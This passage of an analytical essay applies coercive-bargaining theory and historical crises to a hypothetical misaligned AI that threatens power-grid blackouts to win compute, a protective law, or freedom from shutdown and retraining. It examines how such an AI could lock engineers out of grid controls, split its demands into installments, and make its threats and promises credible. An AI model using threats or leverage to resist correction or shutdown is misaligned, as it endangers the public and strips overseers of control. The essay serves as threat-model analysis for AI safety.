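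The assurance mattered as well. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba, which was the main harm the United States was threatening. He also secretly agreed to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and did so six months later. The trade was still only widely suspected when Schelling wrote in 1966, and Kennedy's officials refused to acknowledge it for 25 years. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that the pledge mattered more than the trade, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. He cites research in Russian archives suggesting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to settle without the trade. Since Khrushchev got both, it is hard to be sure that the pledge alone would have been enough.

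A misaligned AI might try something like the quarantine. For example, it could lock engineers out of some grid controls while leaving the power on, and threaten an outage only if they tried to get back in. The engineers would then have to decide whether to risk an outage. But a lockout would not give the AI any compute or legal cover, just as the quarantine did not remove any missiles. The AI would still have to make people act to get either one.

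Schelling warns against overstating the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence. Sometimes nobody believes a deterrent threat until the target crosses the line and the threatener begins to resist. The threatener may still stop the forbidden act partway by making it painful, but only if the act takes time. An AI that runs in many places, and that operators must shut down site by site, could answer each step with a short outage, but an AI that operators can switch off in a second could not. Schelling adds that once both sides are hurting each other, the difference between deterrence and compellence may disappear. A threat meant to deter a shutdown therefore has an advantage over a compellent threat mainly before anyone attempts the shutdown.

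### The assurance dilemma

When a challenger tries to look more dangerous to make its threat credible, it can undermine the assurance that the target will avoid punishment by complying. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this the assurance dilemma in an article summarized in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In the compliance condition, raising p tends to raise r too. If both rise equally, the target has no more reason to comply than before.

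*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* offers some experimental support for this dilemma. In March 2018 the researchers asked 1,028 Americans about an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. When China was stronger, people found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible. The participants were members of the public reading about a hypothetical dispute, so the size of the effects may not carry over to governments.

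Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The challenger may be insincere, as Japan was in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. It may tie several demands to one punishment, so that meeting only one does not prevent the punishment. It may have allies or rivals at home who will punish the target anyway. The concession itself may reveal something that makes the challenger angrier or greedier.

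His four main cases concern attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons:

- **South Africa** refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons.
- **Iraq** dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed them. Saddam Hussein came to believe that his choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and he stopped cooperating.
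- **Libya** gave up its program in 2003 after American and British officials spent months reassuring Muammar Qaddafi. They showed him intelligence they already had, so that he could see that a confession would not give them new reasons to attack. In 2011 American and British air power helped to overthrow him.
- **Iran** accepted limits in 2015 after the United States separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy, and after Israel had decided against a strike for the time being. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

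Later events in Iran illustrate the same fears. According to New Lines Institute's *How to Handle Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, the United States demanded in new talks that Iran give up its whole nuclear program, not just limit enrichment, and Israel then attacked two days before a further round. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, from a Brazilian research center, reports that President Donald Trump first opposed Israel's June 2025 bombing campaign and then endorsed it. Iranian leaders might reasonably have concluded either that Washington could not restrain Israel or that it did not want to. Either conclusion would give them less reason to trust an American promise.

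Compellence can succeed despite the dilemma. Pauly counts at least some concession in 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs, though some of the concessions were temporary and he does not treat the total as a test of his theory. A target may also concede with very little assurance. In 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons program although nobody had tried to reassure it. Its concessions were partial, and it moved some of the work to activities it could more easily deny.

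The compliance condition helps explain this. In the $10 billion blackout example, the government complies only if p exceeds r by more than 25 percentage points. If p is 40 percent, r must be below 15 percent. If p is 90 percent, the government will comply even if r is 60 percent. A frightening enough threat can make up for a poor promise, provided that the behavior that makes the threat frightening doesn't also destroy whatever trust the government had.

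### What could make an AI's promise to stop believable

Pauly's cases involve states, so they apply to an AI only by analogy, but each of his reasons for distrust has a counterpart in the scenario. The AI may be using its demands to stall while it extends its access. It is threatening the same blackout to get both compute and a law, so a government that provides only the compute may get no relief. If there are several copies of the AI, one may make a deal that another ignores. If the AI demands to know about plans to shut it down, an honest answer might provoke the blackout.

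Automating a threat can make it harder to call off. In 1940, the German commander besieging Rotterdam prepared an air raid to make his threat to the city more credible. Rotterdam surrendered, but his order to cancel the raid arrived too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. An AI that set up an automatic blackout to prove its resolve could likewise lose the ability to stop it, particularly if the outage cut its own communications.

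A promise is most believable when the challenger has no reason to break it. Pauly discusses threats that lose their force when the target complies. In 2016 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe unless the European Union helped to pay for their care. Once the money was being used to house refugees in Turkey, he had less reason to send them away. Similarly, an AI whose new compute drew power from the grid it was threatening would have a reason to keep that grid running, though backup power or copies of itself running elsewhere would weaken that reason.

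An AI could give up its access to the grid in stages as it received what it wanted. Engineers might confirm that it had given up the access they knew about, but they couldn't easily rule out a second way in. The AI would also lose the means to enforce any law passed to protect it. Separating the demands would help somewhat. For example, the AI could tie its demand for compute to one region's power and its demand for a law to another's, so that each concession removed a particular danger. Pauly also proposes sanctions that expire unless someone renews them. An AI could say that its threat would expire on a certain date, but people would have no obvious way to check.

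A good record is more useful, because it can strengthen a promise without weakening the threat. According to the paper on the China experiment, a single conspicuous act of restraint may be enough to start one, and some ransomware gangs restore files after payment partly to build such a record. But even after an AI had kept one promise, officials would need to know that the next message came from the same system, and that it still had the same aims and controlled every copy of itself.

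Operators who have left an AI running without losing power have some evidence that they can avoid a blackout by leaving it alone. If the AI then threatens a blackout unless they provide compute, leaving it alone no longer keeps them safe, so they have less reason not to attempt a shutdown. Similarly, Pauly argues in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that compellent goals, such as making North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, can undermine deterrence.

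## Why people resist demands to act

Schelling's reasons mostly concern the challenger, which has to start the harm, set a deadline and make a believable promise. Later scholars looked for reasons that concern the target. Some argue that people mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new, which makes C, the loss from complying, feel larger. Others argue that giving in attracts more demands or strengthens the challenger, either of which raises F, the expected loss from later demands.

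### Losses and forgone gains

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people make risky choices. The theory includes the reference points that Levy describes and holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Sechser mentions that James Davis (2000) and Gary Schaub (2004) used this loss aversion to explain resistance to compellent threats. Someone who must act usually gives up something they already have, whereas refraining may only mean missing out on something they wanted.

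Schaub (2004) points out in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives no reason to think that deterrence is easier than compellence. In that theory, a cost of $1 billion counts the same whether people bear it by acting or by refraining. Compellence would be harder only if some outside factor consistently made it so. Prospect theory can explain the difference by how people value outcomes, without an outside factor.

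The $10 billion blackout shows how large the difference could be. Complying reduced the chance of a blackout by 30 percentage points, so it was worth $3 billion to the government. If the government weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, reducing the risk of that loss matters as much as gaining $6.75 billion. If complying only means doing without a gain, the government will forgo up to $6.75 billion. If it means handing over something the government already has, the 2.25 applies to both losses and cancels out, so the limit is $3 billion again.

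The main weakness of loss aversion as an explanation is that the threatened harm is a loss too. Loss aversion therefore doesn't make people resist a demand to act any more than they would if they weighed losses and gains equally. It makes a demand to refrain easier to accept, but only if refraining feels like forgoing a gain.

The one exception would be if an AI had kept a region short of power for so long that people saw shortages as normal. The return of full power would then feel like a gain, and the government would give up only about $1.3 billion to get it. Levy argues that people are slow to accept a loss as their new reference point, so they would probably take a while to see shortages this way.

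Prospect theory also predicts that people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Complying with a demand for compute is mostly a certain loss, and refusing is a gamble. But the effect is small here. Under Tversky and Kahneman's full 1992 formula, a typical person would accept a certain loss of at most about $2.8 billion to escape a 30 percent chance of losing $10 billion, which is slightly less than the expected loss of $3 billion. They based their estimates on 25 graduate students choosing between gambles, and a cabinet or a utility's board may well behave differently.

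Owners whose baseline is an AI they can switch off would probably feel leaving a rogue AI running as a loss, not a forgone gain. The main drawback of leaving it running, the damage it might do later, is also a loss. The owners' limit would then be closer to $3 billion than to $6.75 billion.

The demand "do not retrain me" fits the theory better, because the developer expects retraining to produce a better AI than the one it has now. Time may also help the AI, because officials who had lived for a year with an uncontrolled system that had done no obvious damage might see a shutdown as an improvement they could do without.

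### Giving in invites more

According to Sechser, the political scientist Barry Posen argued in 1996 that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation, while giving in to a deterrent threat does not. If Posen is right, F should be high for "give me compute" and close to zero for "do not shut me down."

Fear of later demands might also explain why powerful states fail to get their way. States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, who often refuse. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains this with a model in which giving in costs the target some of its reputation for toughness:

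1. The challenger makes a demand, knowing that a target that gives in may face more demands later.
2. If the challenger estimates this reputation cost correctly, it can make up for it by demanding less or by offering something in return. Even a target that worries about its reputation will then give in.
3. A militarily strong challenger is more likely to underestimate the cost. It demands too much or offers too little, and the target refuses.

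In this model, a deal that both sides would prefer to a fight exists, but the strong challenger misjudges the price.

The same thing could happen to a highly capable AI. In the original example, the government accepts a $1 billion demand because F is only $1.5 billion. Now suppose a stronger AI threatens the same blackout, and p is 60 percent while r is still 10 percent. Complying is now worth $5 billion. The AI asks for compute costing $3 billion, assumes F is still $1.5 billion, and expects the government to accept a total of $4.5 billion. But the government thinks such a capable AI will keep making demands, so it puts F at $2.5 billion. It refuses because the total is now $5.5 billion, which is more than complying is worth.

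The stronger AI gets nothing, although the government would have given it compute costing $2 billion. The AI could also have offered something worth more than $500 million in return, such as a list of the flaws it had found in the grid's software, but that would have weakened its threat. A very capable AI might avoid the mistake by studying how officials behaved in the past. But officials have good reason to hide how much they would concede, and some reason to exaggerate their fear of later demands.

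### Finland in 1939

The main example in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns realized that the Soviets were trying to find out how much they could get, and refused to cooperate. Stalin believed that Finland would not dare to resist, and he barely reduced his demands.

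The Soviet Union attacked on November 30. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded. It is hard to say whether the Finns would have done better by complying. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* lists Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania among the few states that gave up homeland territory under threat during the Second World War. The Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

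Sechser also uses the Finnish case to illustrate a simpler model, based on the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In Sechser's version, the target already owns whatever is in dispute, and a refusal leads to a damaging war that either side may win. The challenger can demand a little and almost certainly get it, or demand a lot and risk war. The more military power it has, the more willing it is to demand a lot. But a challenger that believes its target is determined demands less, so threats succeed more often against determined targets.

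A government known for refusing might receive a demand for only a few servers. This could mislead people judging the demand, because its small size would reflect the AI's caution, not how much it ultimately wanted. In experiments with the standard ultimatum game, people also reject offers they consider unfair, even though they lose money by doing so. An AI that considered only the harm a blackout would cause might therefore overestimate how much people would concede.

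### Do people refuse to look tough?

If fear of later demands makes people resist, they should give in more readily to a challenger that cannot easily return. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, found support for this in a dataset of more than 200 coercive threats. An earlier study by Sechser, summarized in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive toward them before or could send forces a long way. These patterns are consistent with fear of later demands, but Sechser acknowledged that the data could not prove it caused the resistance.

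Distance would offer little protection from an AI that can reach any connected power grid and leave copies of itself behind. A less capable AI that depended on a single software flaw might get a concession more easily, because engineers could expect to fix the flaw within weeks and face no further demands.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* disputes part of Sechser's explanation. It argues that targets who don't care about looking tough may still resist, because they believe the challenger will keep making intolerable demands whether or not they give in. The paper cites research on Mao Zedong, who decided after American forces crossed into North Korea in 1950 that war with the United States was inevitable, and disregarded later American promises of restraint.

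These explanations affect different parts of the compliance condition. If refusing would discourage later demands, giving in loses that benefit, so F is high. If later demands will come anyway, they do not belong in F. The target then refuses because it expects to suffer even if it complies, so r is high. An AI could overcome a high F by asking for less, but to overcome a high r it would have to convince people that it would stop once they complied.

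A reputation for refusing demands is useful only if future challengers learn about it and adjust their behavior. Other copies of the AI might, but a system that repeated its demands regardless of the answer would not.

Haun's more basic objection is that weak states resist mainly because the current demand threatens the survival of the state or its government, and that they worry less about what will follow. In February 1991, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush also demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, but he gave it only 48 hours, which would have forced the army to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defenses. Saddam refused because such a retreat would have exposed Iraq's southern border and left his government vulnerable to unrest.

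If Haun is right, a government might give an AI some compute but refuse to pass a law that permanently removed the government's power to shut the AI down. If fear of later demands matters more, the government might refuse even the compute. Both explanations could apply to a large enough demand, so they are difficult to separate in practice.

Refusing on principle can also be a mistake. Treisman (2004) uses models to show that a state with limited resources and many challengers may do better by conceding to one so that it can deter the others. In these models, fighting to protect a reputation makes no sense when the state would lose a lot by fighting, or when the stakes are either very high or very low. He gives Imperial Britain as an example of successful appeasement. A utility with only a few crews who can restore the grid might likewise meet one AI's small demand while it deals with a more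 dangerous attack elsewhere. That works only if the concession doesn't make the first AI much more dangerous.

An AI's power could also weaken its threats. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States can now use force so cheaply that its threats no longer show how determined it is. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is cheap to carry out. He thinks American threats fail because the long ground operations needed to defeat a stubborn opponent are still expensive. An AI could be in a similar position if it could cause one blackout and lose almost nothing, but would risk losing its access to the grid in a long campaign.

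### Concessions that strengthen the challenger

Paying a blackmailer may encourage another demand, and giving him a gun also makes the next demand harder to refuse. The political scientist James Fearon studied bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives Fearon's example of the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whichever side held it would have a decisive military advantage, so neither could safely give it up in a deal.

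This is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some agreement to a fight, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that such problems can cause wars even when neither side is uncertain about the other. A challenger that becomes stronger has new options, so even if it is honest today, it may break its promise after receiving what it wants.

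A two-period example shows why compute can raise F when a payment does not. This year, the AI threatens the usual $10 billion blackout, and complying is worth $3 billion. Next year, the AI will make another threat and extract as much as that threat is worth. With its present compute, it can threaten one region, so it will extract $3 billion. If it receives more compute this year, it can threaten two regions of the same size next year and extract $6 billion. The table compares a demand for compute with a demand for a payment that the AI cannot use to become stronger. Each costs the government $1 billion now.

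| | Payment | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now (C) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost next year if the government complies now | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Cost next year if it refuses now | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra later cost caused by complying (F) | $0 | $3 billion |
| C + F | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Value of complying, (p − r)H | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Decision | Comply | Refuse |

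The government refuses to provide the compute even though it costs the same as the payment and the threat has not changed. The AI might promise not to use the new compute against a second region, but by next year it would gain $3 billion if it broke that promise.

Real payments may be more harmful. Unless someone can stop the purchase, an AI that receives $1 billion can spend it on chips, which raises F just as giving it compute would. Other challengers may also learn from a payment that the government gives in. F stays near zero only if the AI cannot turn what it receives into more power and nobody learns anything useful from the government's decision.

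The example also assumes that the AI's leverage will last until next year. If engineers can secure both regions by then, the AI will have nothing left to threaten, and F is zero even for compute. In that case, the government could provide the compute to gain time. This is probably the best argument for conceding, but officials would need to be confident that the AI couldn't use the new compute to find another way in. An AI that expected to lose its access soon would have a reason to make its demands earlier and more forcefully.

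Small steps can make a deal easier to reach. According to Goldstein, Fearon found that rational opponents may be able to keep avoiding war through bargaining if power shifts gradually. But avoiding a fight this way could still turn out badly for the target. Suppose the AI demands the same compute in ten installments, each backed by the full blackout threat. Each installment costs the government $100 million and adds $300 million to F, so the government would accept every one if it considered them separately. By the end, it would have accepted the whole $4 billion cost it would have refused at the start.

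Concessions of this kind do not fit neatly into Posen's distinction between deterrence and compellence. A law that prevents a shutdown increases the AI's power by taking an option away from people. Leaving the AI running can also increase its power if it uses the time to copy itself or improve its abilities. F can therefore be high for a deterrent demand too, even if nobody hands anything over.

### Bargaining between people and AI

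Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses these ideas to ask whether AI systems and humanity would go to war. He considers AIs that are about as powerful as humanity, have goals that conflict with people's and can anticipate what others will do. He counts any large, sustained and violent conflict as war, including one with a single AI. A threat to one power grid is much smaller than a war, but the bargaining problems are similar.

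He starts from the point that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 percent of whatever they are fighting over. Each side can then expect to end up with 40 percent of its original value. Any division that gives each side more than 40 percent is therefore better for both than war.

The bargain can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 percent, each expects to get 56 percent of what is at stake by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between people and AIs. Test scores do not measure how likely an AI is to win a conflict, there are no past wars between people and AIs to learn from, and researchers understand little about how AI systems make decisions. People may also be overconfident, particularly if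 they doubt that an AI can be a serious opponent.

In the grid scenario, the AI and the government would probably disagree about how long the blackout would last. The AI might expect to keep the power off for weeks and cause $10 billion in damage, while engineers expect to restore it in two days, with $2 billion in damage. With the same probabilities, complying would be worth only $600 million to the government, so it would refuse to provide compute costing $1 billion. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, which could widen the disagreement.

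Goldstein argues that commitment problems would be especially severe because AI systems may become more powerful quickly. More computing power and data tend to improve them, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may help to build better AIs. A side that expects to be overtaken has a reason to attack first. Goldstein cites, among other examples, Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. By the same reasoning, a government might shut an AI down now and accept a blackout because it expected a worse threat next month. Goldstein thinks compromise over an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself would be hard, because even a partial concession would shift some power.

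He also worries that people and AIs would have trouble limiting a conflict once it began. Opponents often limit a conflict by relying on boundaries that are obvious to both sides, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to show it too.

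An AI might have no cities or civilians to protect, so people would have less to offer in return for its restraint. If it promised not to cut power to hospitals, for example, it is unclear what people would promise to spare in return. They might also find it hard to attack the AI without hurting themselves, because its data centers may be in their own cities.

### An AI that does not need to bargain

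A far more capable AI might have no reason to make a deal. Goldstein accepts this limit on his argument. He says bargaining models do not apply when one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting, as when people step on anthills. He thinks there is a wide range of abilities below that point. But an AI that was improving quickly might not stay in that range for long.

The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks well before an AI becomes all-powerful. Suppose an AI has a 95 percent chance of winning a conflict that would destroy only 2 percent of what is in dispute. If they fight, the AI can expect to get about 93 percent and people about 5 percent. They could still agree to give the AI between 93 and 95 percent, but a small error on either side would rule out a deal. Even with a deal, people would keep only 5 to 7 percent.

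An AI that could easily take the compute it wanted, and defend it afterward, would not need to threaten anyone. A demand for compute is therefore some evidence that the AI needs people's cooperation, or at least that taking the compute would be hard or risky. The evidence is not conclusive. Haun notes that a powerful state may make demands while it prepares an invasion, because making a threat takes little effort and might succeed before its forces are ready.

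## How often threats have worked in international crises

Schelling and later scholars thought that demands for action are hard to enforce. If so, states should usually refuse them, and they have, though not by a wide margin. In Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, the targets complied in full 87 times, or 41.4 percent of the time.

That figure uses a fairly strict definition of success, in which the target has to meet the main substance of the demands and has to do so because of the threat. Partial compliance counts as failure, and so does a refusal that the challenger then overcomes by force. Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, so that threat counts as a failure even though the war drove his army out. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the threat of force had faded by then, so Sechser doesn't count it as a success.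 The definition is looser about violence, which he records separately, so a target that gave in after some fighting can still count as having complied.

Many of the threats came from a few states and a few years. Japan made the most (28), largely in the 1930s, followed by the Soviet Union and Britain (26 each) and the United States (21). China was the target of 24 threats, mostly from Japan. The 210 threats are therefore not 210 independent cases. More than half of the episodes involved territory, which a misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to want. A change of policy, the closest match to an AI's demand for a protective law, was at issue in 99, and only 15 involved reparations, the closest match to a demand for payment.

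### What goes along with success

Sechser compared the success rates of different kinds of threat.

| Threats compared | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger had the higher military spending | 59 of 163 (36.2%) |
| Challenger had the lower military spending | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| Challenger had a nuclear advantage | 6 of 33 (18.2%) |
| Challenger had no nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
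| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) |
| Challenger made no show of force | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Challenger was a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |

In the first four rows, challengers with small armies and no nuclear weapons did better, but having a small army or no nuclear weapons probably doesn't make any particular threat more likely to work. Sechser warns that these comparisons look at one characteristic at a time and are no substitute for an analysis of several together. For example, he argues in his bargaining model that stronger challengers tend to make riskier demands, so the size of the demand could matter a great deal.

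An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the pattern. Suppose strong challengers succeed with 70 percent of small demands and 30 percent of large ones, while weak challengers succeed with 60 and 20 percent. Strength then raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for either size of demand. But if strong challengers make large demands 85 percent of the time and weak ones only 10 percent of the time, the strong succeed in 36 percent of their attempts and the weak in 56 percent. That is close to the gap Sechser found, and in this example it arises only because strong challengers make large demands more often.

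No state had nuclear weapons before 1945, so the nuclear comparison puts every threat from the interwar years in the non-nuclear group, which has the higher success rate. In his doctoral dissertation, *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) found that compellent threats became much less successful after the Second World War, although states kept making them at the usual rate. He attributes the decline partly to the American policy of containing the Soviet Union and to new norms. If threats in general became less effective, part of the nuclear gap reflects the period rather than the weapons. It is hard to say how much, because Dziubinski used a broad database of military disputes, many of which involved no demand.

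Challengers with a nuclear advantage succeeded only six times, so two more successes would have raised their success rate from 18 to 24 percent. The challenger plausibly raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons in just one of the six cases, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

The gap for shows of force is the largest in the table and has two possible explanations. Moving troops is expensive and may convince the target that the challenger is serious, which raises p, the chance of harm after a refusal. But a leader who is bluffing, or doesn't care much about the demand, is also less likely to move troops. Mobilization would then identify the serious challengers without making their threats more effective. The very low success rate of threats without a show of force favors the first explanation, because targets that give in at once leave the challenger with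 no need to mobilize, which should raise that rate.

An AI might show force by causing a short outage. We can't infer from Sechser's figures whether this would help its threat succeed, because an outage reveals much more to the target than troops on a border do.

### Success in the case studies

Researchers who study a few crises in depth have mostly found lower success rates. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons examine seven American attempts, from the pressure on Japan in 1941 to the crisis over Kuwait. They judge only two clearly effective, Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962.

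George defines coercive diplomacy as an attempt to make an opponent stop or undo something it has started, using threats and at most a small amount of force to show that the threats are serious. The most ambitious demand is a change in the opponent's government. An attempt fails if the challenger has to defeat the opponent to get its way. George uses "blackmail" for a different kind of threat, one that makes a victim give up something of value. An AI's demand that its operators halt a shutdown therefore resembles the demands in cases of coercive diplomacy more than a demand for compute does.

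Some failures were much worse than a refusal. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil and demanded that it leave China. Japanese leaders knew that war was very risky but decided they had no acceptable alternative. George and Simons mainly blame the size of the demand. In both successes, Cuba and Laos, President Kennedy asked for something limited and offered something in return. Over Cuba he showed his resolve before discussing concessions. Over Laos he first signaled that he would accept a neutral government, and the Communist forces responded with a new offensive. He got an agreement only after committing himself more heavily.

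George and Simons also think it helps if the opponent believes that the challenger cares more about the outcome. An AI facing shutdown could probably persuade people of that more easily than an AI that wanted extra chips. But no single condition was enough. For example, American demands failed in 1941 and 1990 even though they were as clear as those over Cuba.

Robert Art and Patrick Cronin edited a later set of case studies, *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003). The U.S. Institute of Peace's announcement of the book defines coercive diplomacy as the threat or limited use of military force to change the behavior of a state or group. Cebul and two co-authors count 15 cases in the book, with no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. The success rate is therefore zero, or under half if qualified successes count.

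Counting temporary compliance as success also makes a large difference in a larger set of cases. *Coercive Diplomacy* (Jakobsen 2007) lists 37 attempts by Western states between 1990 and 2005 to stop military aggression, weapons programs or terrorism. An attempt counted as a success only if the opponent complied because of the pressure while it could still fight on. Five attempts, or 14 percent, achieved lasting success. In another ten, the opponent complied but later reneged, as Bosnian Serb forces did twice in 1994. Including these temporary successes brings the total to 15 of 37, or 41 percent, almost exactly Sechser's figure.

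Whether a concession has to last depends on what an AI wants. A month of compute might be enough for it to copy itself or find new weaknesses in the grid, but a law that legislators repealed after a month would be worth much less to it.

Jakobsen also proposes a recipe for success: a believable threat to defeat the opponent quickly and with little loss, a deadline, an assurance against further demands, and an inducement. Western states followed it in six of their attempts to stop aggression, and all six brought at least temporary compliance. However, a believable threat is easier to recognize after it has worked. The attempt to make Libya give up its weapons programs succeeded in 2003 without the full recipe, although Jakobsen expects such attempts to fail.

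All these studies concentrate on difficult cases. Jakobsen notes that most governments that fear a military response never start an invasion or a weapons program, so those that go ahead tend to care a great deal about doing so. Researchers also tend to choose prominent crises, so they are less likely to study threats that worked quickly and quietly.

### Testing whether compellence is harder

At first sight, deterrence has worked more often than compellence. Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, or 59 percent, where success meant roughly that the feared attack on another state did not happen. In a study of the great powers, Vesna Danilovic (2002) found a success rate of 50 percent. Sechser compares these rates with the 41 percent he found for compellent threats and tentatively concludes that compellent threats are somewhat less likely to work.

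Both deterrence studies concern threats to protect somebody else, whereas an AI that forbids its own shutdown is protecting itself. People generally find it easier to believe that someone will fight for their own survival than for an ally's, so deterrence could succeed more often in the AI's case. Researchers also disagree about which outcomes count as successes. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers kept their hold on it by supplying it from the air. Lebow and Stein point out that Huth and Russett counted this as a success for deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure.

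Lebow and Stein's count would reverse the usual finding that deterrence succeeds more often than compellence. They find at most two successes in ten genuine attempts at deterrence. They also list eight crises from the same research that they think were really compellence by the defending state. Five of those succeeded, including Laos in 1961, and three failed, including the American effort to make North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong. Compellence then looks about three times as successful as deterrence. There are far too few cases to establish that, but the reversal shows how much the usual finding depends on who classifies them.

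Walter Petersen's 1986 study compared 58 episodes of compellence between 1848 and 1973 with cases of deterrence. According to Sechser, Petersen found that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed. Sechser doubts this result because Petersen counted faits accomplis as compellence and assumed that every war between states followed a failed compellent threat, even when the war began with a surprise attack, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. That assumption makes compellence look less successful than it was.

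An experiment could avoid these problems by testing the same threat with opposite demands, one to act and one to refrain. In the survey on a Chinese threat, described earlier, every participant read about the same demand, so the survey does not directly test whether people resist demands to act more than demands to refrain.

#### Threats that never enter the record

Successful deterrence often goes unobserved. Suppose 100 governments consider attacking a neighbor that has a powerful ally. Eighty drop the idea because of the ally, and no outsider learns that they considered it. The other 20 start preparing to attack, and 12 of them stop after the ally warns them. A researcher who studies the crises will find 12 successes in 20, or 60 percent, but the ally deterred 92 of the 100 governments.

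A crisis usually starts because general deterrence, the discouraging effect of an opponent's power in ordinary times, has already begun to fail. Data on crises can therefore be misleading. Fearon showed that an alliance may be associated with failed deterrence once a crisis is under way, because a state that challenges a known ally of a great power is likely to be unusually determined. The alliance may still have deterred many less determined states that never appear in the data.

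Conversely, a state that was never going to attack can appear to have been deterred. Lebow and Stein mention Indonesia's threats to seize West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, from the Netherlands. The chief of staff of Indonesia's armed forces warned that an invasion could not begin before mid-1962, and the two sides reached a settlement before his forces were ready. The absence of an invasion is therefore weak evidence that a threat prevented one.

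It is easier to tell when a compellent threat has worked than when a deterrent one has. Sechser thinks a challenger is unlikely to demand something the target already meant to give up, and he knows of no such case in his data. But challengers may not make threats when they expect a refusal, which would raise the recorded success rate. More than 90 percent of Sechser's cases appeared in the news at the time, so he could also have missed threats that both sides kept secret because the target gave in quickly.

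An AI that privately threatened one executive would create the same gap in the record. The executive would probably report a threat that failed, but both the executive and the AI might have reasons to keep quiet about one that worked. Officials who counted only the known threats would then conclude that threats from AI systems rarely work.

These problems could make deterrence look better or worse than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Schelling's reasoning is still a good argument that compellence is harder than deterrence. The usual counts of how often threats succeed are consistent with his argument but add little support for it.

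### The dispute over nuclear threats

If the power to do enormous damage were enough to make people comply, nuclear weapons should be excellent tools for compellence. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) found some evidence that they are. In 36 crises that involved at least one nuclear-armed state, states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail over opponents without them. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

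Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) analyzed Sechser's dataset of 210 threats in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a book on nuclear coercion. They found that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded no more often than others, even against targets without nuclear weapons.

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. About 85 percent of the crises in the data set Beardsley and Asal used involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data set lists this as a victory for Washington and a defeat for Moscow, although neither had demanded anything of the other. It also lists the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, without separating the failed threat from the successful war. Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that such cases are weak evidence about whether threats work.

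They give three reasons why nuclear weapons help so little:

- Nuclear weapons can destroy a city but are not much use for seizing and keeping one.
- Using them would bring enormous political and economic costs.
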